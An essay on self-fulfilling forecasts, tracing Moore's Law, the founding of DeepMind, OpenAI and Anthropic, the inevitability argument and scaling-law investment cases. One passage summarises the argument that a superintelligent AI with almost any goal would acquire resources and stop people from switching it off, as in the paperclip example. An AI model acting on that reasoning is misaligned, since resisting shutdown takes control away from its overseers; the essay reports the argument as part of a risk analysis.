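Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold increase into its causes. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let about 32 times as many components fit in the same area, which together gave a 640-fold increase. The remaining factor of about 100 came from what he called "circuit and device cleverness", such as wasting less of the surface on insulation and wiring. He thought cleverness could contribute only another factor of four, so he predicted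 that the doubling time would lengthen from one year to about two by the end of the decade.

Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies the number of components by 1,024, compared with 32 for doubling every two years. (The often quoted figure of 18 months would give about 100, but Moore denied ever using it.) The two-year rate was about right, but the slowdown came earlier than Moore had predicted. He had expected charge-coupled memories to sustain annual doubling for a few more years, and when they failed, chips had fewer components than he had forecast.

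Mollick concludes that Moore's Law is a series of different laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. He found that the density of memory chips doubled about every 26 months from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s. (The number of components per chip grew faster because chips were also getting larger.) People adopted this rate as Moore's Law after the trend had begun, which made the forecast look more accurate than it had been.

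### How the forecast became a target

Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody had planned a business around his 1975 forecast. But in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, Lécuyer (2020) writes that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors. In this account, Moore and his colleagues promoted it because Intel could not keep up the pace unless other companies developed the necessary materials and machines. The two accounts are compatible if the promotion took time to work. Mollick finds that by the mid-1980s people in the industry closely identified its pace with Moore's Law.

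Chip makers had good reason to want a shared schedule. Schaller reports that the cost of a chip factory, in 1995 dollars, rose from $14 million in 1966 to $1.5 billion in 1995, and that an advanced factory became obsolete within three to five years. Chip makers therefore had to decide what to produce well before they could sell anything.

It also depended on separate companies for the machines that print circuits on silicon. Those companies had to start designing a machine for finer lines before any chip maker could use it, and it would be a costly failure if chip makers weren't ready to buy it. Software companies planned ahead too, writing programs that needed more memory and faster processors because they expected both to be cheap soon. Microsoft's Basic grew from 4,000 lines of code in 1975 to about half a million 20 years later. Each of these investments paid off only if the others were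 ready at about the same time, and a published curve gave everyone a date to aim for.

The industry later wrote the dates down. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American trade body, organised the first national roadmap, which set out what each generation of chips would require over the next 15 years. According to the National Academies' *International Technology Roadmaps*, hundreds of scientists and engineers from companies, universities and government worked on it. A central assumption of the 1994 edition was that Moore's Law would continue. The roadmap became international in 1998, when Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined the United States in sponsoring it.

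In 1996 Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". He explained that everyone in the industry recognised that they would fall behind if they didn't "stay on essentially that curve". Believing that competitors would follow the curve was enough to make a chip maker follow it too, even if it didn't think the curve was a law of nature.

### Whether chips would have improved as fast anyway

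Moore and his readers also had the same evidence. In *Moore's Law at Forty*, Moore (2006) acknowledged that others were making similar projections in the 1960s. So chips might have improved at much the same rate if he had published nothing.

Physics gave companies a strong reason to shrink transistors. Halving a transistor's length and width lets four fit in the space of one, and Moore had noted in 1965 that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit area. Carver Mead, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, helped work out these scaling rules, and a comprehensive analysis published in 1972 indicated that the trend could continue. But the rules relate size to performance, not to time, so they explain why companies wanted smaller transistors but not why each generation took two or three years instead of five.

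Mead said Moore's observation "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going", which led him and others to do the calculations that then persuaded more people. This is a participant's recollection, but it describes how a forecast could have changed what researchers worked on.

Another explanation is the learning curve, the tendency in many industries for a product's cost to fall by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* describes an argument by Walden Rhines, a veteran chip-industry executive, that the learning curve accounts for the trend without any self-fulfilling prophecy. If C is the cost of a transistor and N is the number made so far, then C = aN^(-b), where a and b are constants. If each doubling of N cuts the cost by 30 percent and N doubles every year, the cost falls by 30 percent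 a year. The actual decline was similar, at more than 30 percent a year for 50 years, according to Scientific American's *Moore's Law and the Future of Solid-State Electronics*.

The calculation doesn't include a forecast, but it also doesn't explain why N grew. N grew because companies kept building factories and customers kept buying chips, and Moore's Law may have influenced those decisions. So even if a learning curve describes the trend correctly, the forecast may still have affected it.

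Competition might also have set the pace. In Mollick's account, almost all the American companies ran into delays when they tried ambitious new techniques on 64-kilobit memory chips. Japanese companies upgraded their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Previously, such delays would have held up the whole generation of chips, but now they gave the market to foreign rivals. Being late would have hurt a company in the same way even if Moore had never made his forecast.

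But the curve may have helped to create those rivals. In a September 1997 interview, Gibbs's *Gordon E. Moore*, Moore called his law the best thing he ever did for the Japanese semiconductor industry. Once Japanese companies saw that each generation of memory chips held four times as much as the last, they knew where the industry was going and could plan for it. A Japanese government programme also paid about $250 million towards research by five of these companies from 1976 to 1979, so the forecast was at most part of the reason for their success.

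IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* argues that nothing about the trend was inevitable, because engineers and companies had to work to sustain it. Moore estimated in 1997 that the industry spent $20 billion to $30 billion a year on research and development. The trend clearly needed effort, but companies might have made the same effort without a forecast. According to Mead, the capacity of hard disks in personal computers grew about a thousandfold in roughly a decade, as fast as Moore originally forecast for chips, although no forecast about disks was nearly as famous.

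So chips would likely have improved exponentially even without Moore's Law. The forecast probably made the improvement more regular, and perhaps faster, but nobody has measured by how much.

### Ahead of the roadmap, then behind it

In the late 1990s, new chips arrived earlier than the roadmap had scheduled, so companies were not simply following it. The table compares the 1992 plan, as reproduced by the National Academies, with dates from JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association, and the trade publication Semiconductor Digest (2001). Sizes are in nanometres, or billionths of a metre.

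| Size of the smallest features | Date in the 1992 roadmap | Date reached | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1998 | 1997 | 1 |
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | 2 |
| 130 (120 in the roadmap) | 2004 | 2001 | Almost 3 |

Each generation of chips had features about 0.7 times as wide as the last, which halved the area of a component (0.7² ≈ 0.5). *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003), part of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, shows that the schedule in the 1994 edition was one such step every three years, but companies took one every two. Over six years, the plan would have made chips four times as dense, and the actual pace made them eight times as dense.

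The roadmap may have caused its own error. Moore said in 1997 that each company tried to get ahead of the curve, so a published date of 2001 gave companies a reason to aim for 2000 or 1999. That may be partly why 180-nanometre chips existed by 2001, as predicted, and why they arrived before that year rather than in it. A forecast can be self-fulfilling about whether something happens by a date and self-defeating about the date itself.

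Later editions brought their dates forward to catch up. The 1997 edition forecast 130-nanometre chips for 2003, the 1999 edition for 2002 and the 2001 edition for 2001. These revisions also suggest a simpler explanation, that the roadmap was following the industry. The faster pace coincided with a boom in personal computers, which could have paid for it whatever dates the roadmap gave.

Eventually the industry fell behind. In the mid-2000s, shrinking transistors stopped reducing their power use in proportion, and processor speeds levelled off because faster chips would have overheated. Intel fell behind too, although few companies can have believed in Moore's Law more firmly or had more to gain from keeping it going. In 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that each new generation was taking closer to two and a half years than two. Intel had planned to introduce its next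 process, 10-nanometre, in 2016 but did not use it for large-volume production until 2019.

Intel's troubles were partly its own, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC overtook it in those years, but costs rose for every chipmaker. Schaller had noted in 1996 that the cost of a factory doubled between 1984 and 1990 while chip performance tripled, but that the next doubling of cost seemed likely to improve performance by only 50 percent. In 2018 GlobalFoundries, one of the few companies still making advanced chips, abandoned its next generation because matching its rivals would cost too much.

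The shortfall adds up over half a century. Doubling every two years from 65,000 components in 1975 would have produced a chip with about 1.5 trillion by 2024. Nvidia's leading AI processor of 2024 had 208 billion transistors on two chips, or about 104 billion on each, roughly a fifteenth of the projected number. The average doubling time since 1975 was therefore a little under two and a half years. This comparison is rough, because the 1975 chip was a memory chip and Nvidia's is a processor. Live Science's *Computer scientist lays out 'Moore's law'* mentions a 2024 chip with 4 trillion transistors, but it takes up most of a silicon wafer, the disc that manufacturers normally cut into many chips.

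Forecasts that Moore's Law would soon end were not self-fulfilling either, although they reached much the same readers. In the mid-1990s the industry analyst Dan Hutcheson predicted that the price of a transistor would stop falling between 2003 and 2005, after which there would be no economic reason to make transistors smaller. Companies kept shrinking them well after 2005. A company that believed him and stopped early would have lost customers to any rival that continued, so the prediction gave no company a reason to stop first.

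Moore's Law shows that a forecast can coordinate many companies when each gains by matching the others. A chip maker that moved much faster than the rest would lack suitable machines, and a much slower one would have to sell its chips after prices had fallen. Either a two-year or a three-year cycle might then have sustained itself, and a published schedule could help settle which one the industry followed. The schedule could not make companies keep a pace that engineers could not achieve or that customers would not pay for. The example, which Sarma and colleagues also use, applies to AI only to the extent that laboratories and their suppliers depend on each other's timing.

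## Warnings about superintelligence and the founding of the AI laboratories

A few researchers had warned that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could wipe out humanity. Some of the people who took this warning most seriously decided to build advanced AI themselves. They included the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI laboratories, who acted partly because the warning frightened them. Chip makers, by contrast, had followed Moore's Law because they wanted the progress it predicted.

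### The warnings and DeepMind's first investor

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve its own design could soon far surpass human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, later argued that such a machine could be dangerous. They reasoned that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal, however trivial, and that almost any goal gives it a reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off. A superintelligence with the goal of making paperclips might therefore use up everything that people need to live.

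Yudkowsky and Bostrom's forecast was conditional: they expected a catastrophe if someone built a superintelligence before anyone knew how to control it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom also warned that developers racing each other would neglect safety. But the idea of building a safe system first was already part of this tradition, and Yudkowsky himself hoped for years that a small, careful team could do it.

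Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence and already thought it dangerous. That summer he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Around the same time they met Peter Thiel, an investor who also gave money to the institute, and he became DeepMind's first major backer. Yudkowsky helped introduce Thiel to Hassabis and Legg, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

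Hassabis and Legg meant to build AGI before they met Thiel, and an investor could have backed them for the possible profit without fearing superintelligence. Their introduction to Thiel is therefore not evidence that the warning persuaded anyone. The connection is clearer for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, because Yudkowsky's essays convinced him that AI was dangerous. Tallinn invested in DeepMind, and in 2021 he led Anthropic's first large funding round.

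### Musk, Altman and the emails of 2015

Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The digital humanities scholar James O'Sullivan quotes the remark in *The Politics of Superintelligence* (2025).

It is less clear that the book changed his mind. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the case came to trial in April 2026. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk testifies against OpenAI, seeking Sam Altman's ouster* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury Musk had worried about intelligent machines since college. Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In testimony quoted in Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, he recalled asking Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. He said Page replied that this would be fine as long as AI survived,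 and called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Published accounts date the quarrel to 2013 or 2015. If it was 2013, Musk was already alarmed when he read Bostrom, and the book gave him a fuller argument for his fear.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, which put the best-known AGI project under Larry Page. Musk testified that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that there was "no counterbalance", according to The Journal's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman*.

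Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had also read Bostrom. On 25 May 2015 he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was "going to happen anyway", he continued, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these messages, which became public through the lawsuit and OpenAI's own releases.

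The two men also considered asking governments to act. Musk testified that he met President Obama in 2015 to explain his fears, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Altman was planning a public letter about regulation, but in June 2015 he suggested delaying it until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed. So the same warning could have led them to campaign for limits on AI before they built any.

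OpenAI launched as a non-profit that December. Musk wanted the announcement to promise $1 billion instead of $100 million, so that the project would not sound "hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. (His lawyer put his actual donations at about $38 million over roughly five years.)

In February 2016 Musk wrote to his colleagues that the probability of DeepMind creating what he called "a deep mind" was rising every year. He thought it would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years, though it might not pass 50 percent. He concluded that OpenAI should redouble its efforts to hire the best people and work with "a high sense of urgency". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that nobody could build AI yet because the key ideas were missing.

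DeepMind had built nothing of the kind by 2019, though that is only weak evidence against a forecast of a little over 10 percent. Musk was willing to err on the high side, writing that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible for one company, just as withdrawing savings is sensible for one depositor who half-believes a rumour about the bank. But if every laboratory overestimates its rivals, they will all hurry more than the facts justify.

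The emails are better evidence of the founders' motives than the testimony. By 2026 Musk owned a competing AI company, xAI, and was seeking $150 billion in damages. The jury found in May that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case on that basis, so the court never decided why the founders acted as they did. Musk and Altman had expressed much the same fears privately in 2015, before they had a product to sell or a lawsuit to win. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, his colleagues described him as worried that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

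After a split within OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who had led research there, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. In its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic explained that safety research on the most advanced models requires access to them, and therefore an organisation that can build them and still put safety first. The constitution it published in January 2026 for its Claude models is closer to Altman's email. It describes the company's position as a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for careful developers to be among the leaders.

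### The inevitability argument

The inevitability argument is the reasoning that a technology will be built anyway, so it is better to build it oneself. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. The outcome depends on who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than whoever would otherwise be first.
4. By joining, we will not increase the danger by more than our care reduces it.

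In his email, Altman claimed that AGI was coming anyway and implied that it mattered who built it. Elsewhere, the correspondence shows the founders' confidence in their own care. In June 2015 Altman proposed making safety "a first-class requirement". Six months later he told Musk that the new staff were joking that DeepMind's job offers did not have "do the right thing" on their side. In the 2015 emails, none of the founders discussed whether a second laboratory would speed up the first.

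Even if AGI is inevitable, a new laboratory that is more careful than the existing one can increase the risk of catastrophe, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20 percent if the existing laboratory works alone. The newcomer would run a risk of only 10 percent if it finished first, and it has an even chance of doing so. If nothing else changes, its entry lowers the overall risk to 15 percent. But competition may leave both laboratories less time for testing. If this multiplies both risks by 1.5, the newcomer's risk becomes 15 percent and the existing laboratory's 30 percent, so the overall risk rises to 22.5 percent. The newcomer lowers the overall risk only if competition raises both laboratories' risks by less than a third.

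The argument also combines two incompatible views of AGI. When Altman wrote that AI was going to happen anyway, he took the view of weak determinism, as if AGI were as far beyond his influence as Halley's comet. But he was proposing to recruit many of the world's top 50 or so researchers to build AGI. If the plan worked at all, AGI's arrival would depend partly on him.

A defender could answer that the forecast was about whether AGI would arrive, while the plan affected only when it arrived and who built it. That is coherent and probably the best reading of the email, but it doesn't justify the conclusion, because the warning was about timing. In Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's account, the danger comes from building superintelligence before anyone can control it, so bringing AGI forward by five years could do great harm even if it was bound to arrive eventually.

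Each new laboratory also makes the premise of inevitability more convincing to the next. Musk and Altman pointed to Google. Anthropic's founders could point to Google and OpenAI, and Musk, who founded xAI in 2023, could point to all three. Later the companies also cited the forecast of a race with China. A promise by any one laboratory to stop would now achieve little, though it would have achieved much more in 2015. The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026) reports that Musk conceded in a July 2026 interview that his attempt to offset Google, and the later departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI, had sped up the race.

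Some evidence suggests that competition has made the laboratories less careful. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would harm it too much. *'They're playing with our lives'* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models. However, Anthropic says it had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. This is the kind of restraint we would expect if the argument were right, but it ended in March 2023, when Anthropic released Claude to the public after ChatGPT had already started the rush.

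### Whether comparable laboratories would have appeared anyway

In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". In the full message, reproduced by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when the idea was far from respectable, and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize.

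*Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a reposted press report, says Yudkowsky recalled on a podcast that he cried alone at night after OpenAI's creation and thought, "Oh, so this is what humanity will elect to do." The report also suggests that Altman was teasing him. Even if Altman was sincere, he had a motive to share responsibility for his own decision. Altman's account is still believable because it explains how a warning can have the opposite of its intended effect. Yudkowsky argued both that superintelligence was possible and that building it carelessly would be fatal, and readers could accept the first claim while disagreeing about who was careless.

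How much the warnings mattered depends on what would have happened without them, and the answer differs for each laboratory.

DeepMind was founded in 2010, before the boom in deep learning (the training of large neural networks), so the boom cannot explain its founding. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network in an image-recognition contest and won by a wide margin, which persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Few investors in 2010 would have considered a company that aimed at AGI, so an introduction to one who would could have mattered a lot. But DeepMind needed only one rich investor who believed in its goal, and Hassabis and Legg might have found someone else.

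By the time of Altman's email, large companies were already spending heavily. Google had started a deep learning group in 2011 and bought Hinton's start-up in 2013, and Facebook opened its own AI laboratory that year. They did not need to fear superintelligence to do this, because neural networks improved products such as image search and speech recognition. An email from February 2016 by Greg Brockman, another of OpenAI's founders, shows what researchers could earn:

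| Employer | Pay listed by Brockman for one researcher, per year |
|---|---|
| Facebook | About $1.25 million (verbal offer) |
| Facebook | $800,000, much of it in shares |
| Google | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares |
| Apple | $550,000 in cash, probably with shares on top |
| DeepMind | $250,000 in total |
| OpenAI, founding team | $275,000 in cash, plus shares in Y Combinator |

So there would have been well-funded AI laboratories in 2016 even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written nothing. The table also suggests that OpenAI's mission changed people's decisions, because some of its staff gave up a great deal of money to join. But in its first months OpenAI probably did more to move AI researchers between employers than to increase their number. For example, Musk testified that he was "instrumental" in recruiting Sutskever, who was at Google and would presumably have gone on studying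 neural networks there.

OpenAI's launch made AI researchers more expensive to hire. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind would make counteroffers to the whole staff the next day. He asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000, and OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the day after the launch. By September 2016, OpenAI was negotiating to buy $60 million worth of computing from Microsoft for $10 million.

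The larger effect came later, in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT after steadily increasing the size of its models, and Google hurried to follow. Language models of this kind would probably have arrived without OpenAI, because Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind them, in 2017, and Google already had chatbots that it kept from the public. Google's caution suggests that the public race would have started later, perhaps by a few years, although nobody can say how long Google would have waited or whether another start-up would have moved first.

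Musk's lawyer told the jury that without Musk there would be no OpenAI, "pure and simple", while Musk testified that he would have started a non-profit "with or without" Altman and Brockman. Both statements served his case. Together with the emails, they make it fairly likely that OpenAI would not have been founded without fear of superintelligence, which motivated both Musk's funding and Altman's proposal. Anthropic depended on OpenAI for most of its founders and on investors such as Tallinn for its first money, so without the warnings it would hardly have existed in its present form.

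Fear of AI may also have made these laboratories safer than their replacements would have been. *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), an online discussion, covers money that people and organizations worried about AI risk gave to the laboratories or invested in them, including a grant to OpenAI from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Ryan Greenblatt argued there that this was quite likely the foundation's best grant, judged against what would have happened without it, because it was meant to gain a seat on OpenAI's board and the extra money hardly mattered. But the board turned out to have limited power. When it dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and he was back within days.

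### The critics and the laboratories' reply

O'Sullivan thinks the forecast of superintelligence is largely a means of gaining power, or "politics masked as predictions". In his account, executives who warn of catastrophe present themselves as the only people fit to prevent it, which helps them attract capital and avoid democratic control. He calls the process "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors fund AGI because it seems near, researchers go where the money is, and governments delay regulation to avoid handicapping their own companies. Other kinds of AI research then lack money and people, and the prediction comes true because it "commanded resources".

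This is a clear description of a self-fulfilling forecast, and much of it fits the history of OpenAI. The private emails are evidence that the founders' fear was sincere, though they could also have made use of the forecast. The emails show that they thought hard about publicity, and Musk wrote that "the whole point" of the launch announcement was to attract top talent.

O'Sullivan is less convincing on timelines. He observes that since the mid-20th century researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades, and argues that the date is always near enough to justify investment but far enough away to postpone accountability. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doesn't fit this pattern. For years he assumed that any catastrophic risk was remote, but when ChatGPT appeared, he concluded that the field was much further along than he and many colleagues had thought.

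Bengio (2026) accepts the warning but rejects what the laboratories infer from it. In an open letter published in October 2026, after a series of resignations over safety, he urged employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Each American company, he wrote, believes that it must build superintelligence before the others because only it will use the technology morally, and they all say that America must build it before China. He rejects both claims, arguing that no company and neither country is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, it matters little whether one builder would be much more careful than another, because careful builders would fail too.

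Bengio also attacked the belief that nobody can stop the race. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and Bengio answered that the heads of the laboratories do not act as if they believe it. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, on colleagues who accepted that "the whole race is happening" and concentrated on making their own work as safe as possible. If enough people thought this way, the race would continue even if it could have been stopped.

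Bengio cites the United States' 1946 proposal for international control of atomic weapons, which collapsed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. He takes this as a warning about a choice that governments failed to make, but a laboratory head could cite it as evidence that they will fail again. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate AI in time, and he has responded by founding LawZero, a non-profit that builds AI meant to be safe by design. It has more than $200 million in commitments from Canada and Germany. LawZero has no shareholders, and he describes it as running its own race, but it too rests on the hope that careful people can build the technology better.

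The laboratories reply that abstaining would leave the field to less careful builders. Many of their employees reasoned the same way when they joined. Huxiu's *Why Are Top AI Researchers Defecting from Their Own Companies?* (2026), a Chinese article, discusses New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It reports that they had known about the dangers from the start, that some had joined because of them, and that they later lost trust in the companies' leaders.

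The reply is stronger now than it was in 2015. One laboratory's withdrawal would leave several others at work, and a safety researcher who resigns gives up information and influence that outsiders lack, as Bengio concedes. But the reply depends on the companies being able to carry on much as before. A company can replace one safety researcher fairly easily, perhaps with someone less worried. If a large share of its safety researchers left together, it would have trouble finding others with the same skills, and the departures might slow its next model.

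## Scaling curves and Situational Awareness as cases for investment

The AI laboratories soon needed more money for computing than donors would give them. From 2020 they could show investors a curve, based on research at OpenAI, showing that language models improve at a steady rate as developers use more computing to train them. A company could use the curve to estimate how good its next model would be before paying to train it.

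### What a scaling law predicts

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. Its error, called the loss, is high when it gives little probability to the tokens that actually come next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of widely varying sizes and found that the loss follows a power law. If developers make the best use of an amount of computing C, the loss L is

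L(C) = (K / C)^0.050

where K is a constant of about 310 million petaflop-days. (A machine that performs a million billion operations a second does one petaflop-day of work in a day.)

Using ten times as much computing divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which reduces it by 11 percent. Going from one petaflop-day to ten, for example, lowers the loss from 2.66 to 2.37. The probability that the model typically assigns to the correct next token then rises from about 7 percent to about 9.4 percent. Reducing the loss by another 11 percent takes another tenfold increase in computing, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much computing.

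The formula describes a pattern found in experiments, and nobody has derived it from a deeper theory of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such laws as local, because different experiments give different slopes. The curve must also flatten eventually, since even a perfect model could not always predict the next word. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop-days of computing, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten. Within its range, the method has worked well. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing.

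### How a correction changed what laboratories built

The 2020 paper also advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models about five times larger, measured in parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but only to double the training text. Developers accordingly built very large models. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and concluded that this advice was wrong. They found that model size and text should grow equally, each by about 3.2 times for ten times the computing power.

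DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computing power as its earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla beat Gopher and other large models on a wide range of tests.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 | 300 | 1.1 |
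| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 | 270 | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 | 1,400 | 20 |

Part of the earlier mistake came from how Kaplan and colleagues scheduled training. Training usually adjusts a model by smaller and smaller amounts, and they used the same schedule of adjustments for runs of every length. A run they judged partway through therefore looked worse than it would have if the schedule had been set to end there.

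This is one of the clearer cases of a published forecast changing a decision in AI. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the trend toward ever larger models to the 2020 result, and they were partly describing their own laboratory. The larger models did outperform their predecessors, which seemed to confirm the advice, but almost nobody tried the cheaper alternative. A government that always takes an expert's advice has the same difficulty discovering that another policy would have been better.

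The correction spread just as quickly. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) credits it with moving the field's attention from model size alone to the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter did not become a fixed rule either. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the result, mentions later work in which better text lowered the ideal ratio. Developers have since gone far above 20 because a small model with extra training costs more to make than the ideal one but less to run, which matters once millions of people use it.

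### From predicted error to money

A scaling law is a conditional forecast of how much error a model will make given a certain amount of computing. It doesn't predict when or whether anyone will buy that computing. Suppose a laboratory wants a model that needs 1,000 times the computing of its current one. If its budget buys 3.2 times as much computing each year as the year before, it will get there in about six years. If the budget buys only twice as much each year, it will need about ten. The scaling law is equally correct in both cases. Only a forecast about the budget can easily fulfil itself, because the people who set the budget are reading the scaling law.

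Investors also had to assume that a lower loss would make a model more useful and that customers would pay for the improvement. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that researchers still had to find out whether lower loss meant better results on real language tasks.

Laboratories have made all these assumptions together when raising money. Kaplan and McCandlish were among the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic. In April 2023 TechCrunch described a document in which Anthropic asked investors to fund a model ten times more capable than any then available, at an expected cost of $1 billion over 18 months. Anthropic also told them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. An investor who believed this had a reason to invest immediately, regardless of the returns in the first few years.

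The sums have since grown several hundredfold. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) takes its figure from the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, evidently because it counts more of them. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At that rate, $800 billion is nearly 12 years' revenue, so the commitments make sense only if the company expects to grow very fast.

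Mowshowitz reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI. He reports that Anthropic warns investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Lawyers write such warnings partly to protect the company from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't prove that Anthropic's managers think this outcome is likely. But Anthropic has still told investors what its spending depends on.

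Anthropic is only one customer. The four largest American builders of data centres, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and early in 2026 they planned to spend more than $600 billion that year. Much of this spending is for ordinary cloud services and advertising systems, which would need new computers even if nobody expected AGI.

Forecasters now treat this spending as evidence. Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the more robust signs that AGI is getting closer, because it represents informed bets by people who stand to lose money. They give specific AGI dates a low rating. But some of those investors invested because they had read the forecasts. Forecasters who then cite the investment as independent support count the same evidence twice.

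### The length of tasks that AI can complete

Few investors have an intuition about loss, but METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a measure that is easier to grasp. METR records how long skilled people take to finish a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the tasks to AI models. A model's score is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

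Sarma and colleagues cite METR's finding that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 METR updated its method and found a doubling time of a little over four months for models released since 2023. The difference is large. A model that can do one-hour tasks needs a bit more than five doublings to manage a 40-hour working week. That takes about three years at the slower rate and less than two at the faster one. (A success rate of one half is also a low standard for work that nobody checks.)

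Unlike a scaling law, which plots performance against computing, METR's curve plots it against time, so it includes the effect of budgets that grew every year. The trend would probably slow if budgets stopped growing. Anyone who extends the curve to 2028 is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that investors will keep funding that growth.

It is hard to show that METR's curve has determined anybody's budget. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments watch it, and suggest that planners drop the assumptions behind longer timelines once AI can finish software projects of several weeks by itself. Their advice isn't evidence that anyone has followed it. Investors talk about AI agents working for days or weeks on end, but they could have got the idea from using the models.

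### The argument of *Situational Awareness*

The best-known attempt to derive a date from these curves is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published that June. He was in his early twenties and had worked on OpenAI's safety research until the company dismissed him in April. According to his account in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had shown a safety document to outside experts, and OpenAI treated this as a leak.

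Aschenbrenner measured progress in orders of magnitude, or tenfold gains. Computing for the largest models was growing about 3.2-fold a year, or half an order of magnitude. Better algorithms contributed a similar gain, for a combined tenfold gain a year. He added a looser category, "unhobbling", for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can use a computer. He wrote that these gains had taken models from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 in 2019 to that of a clever high-school pupil with GPT-4 in 2023. He expected another jump of that size by 2027, which made AGI by then "strikingly plausible". Hundreds of millions of copies of it could then do AI research and compress a decade of progress into a year.

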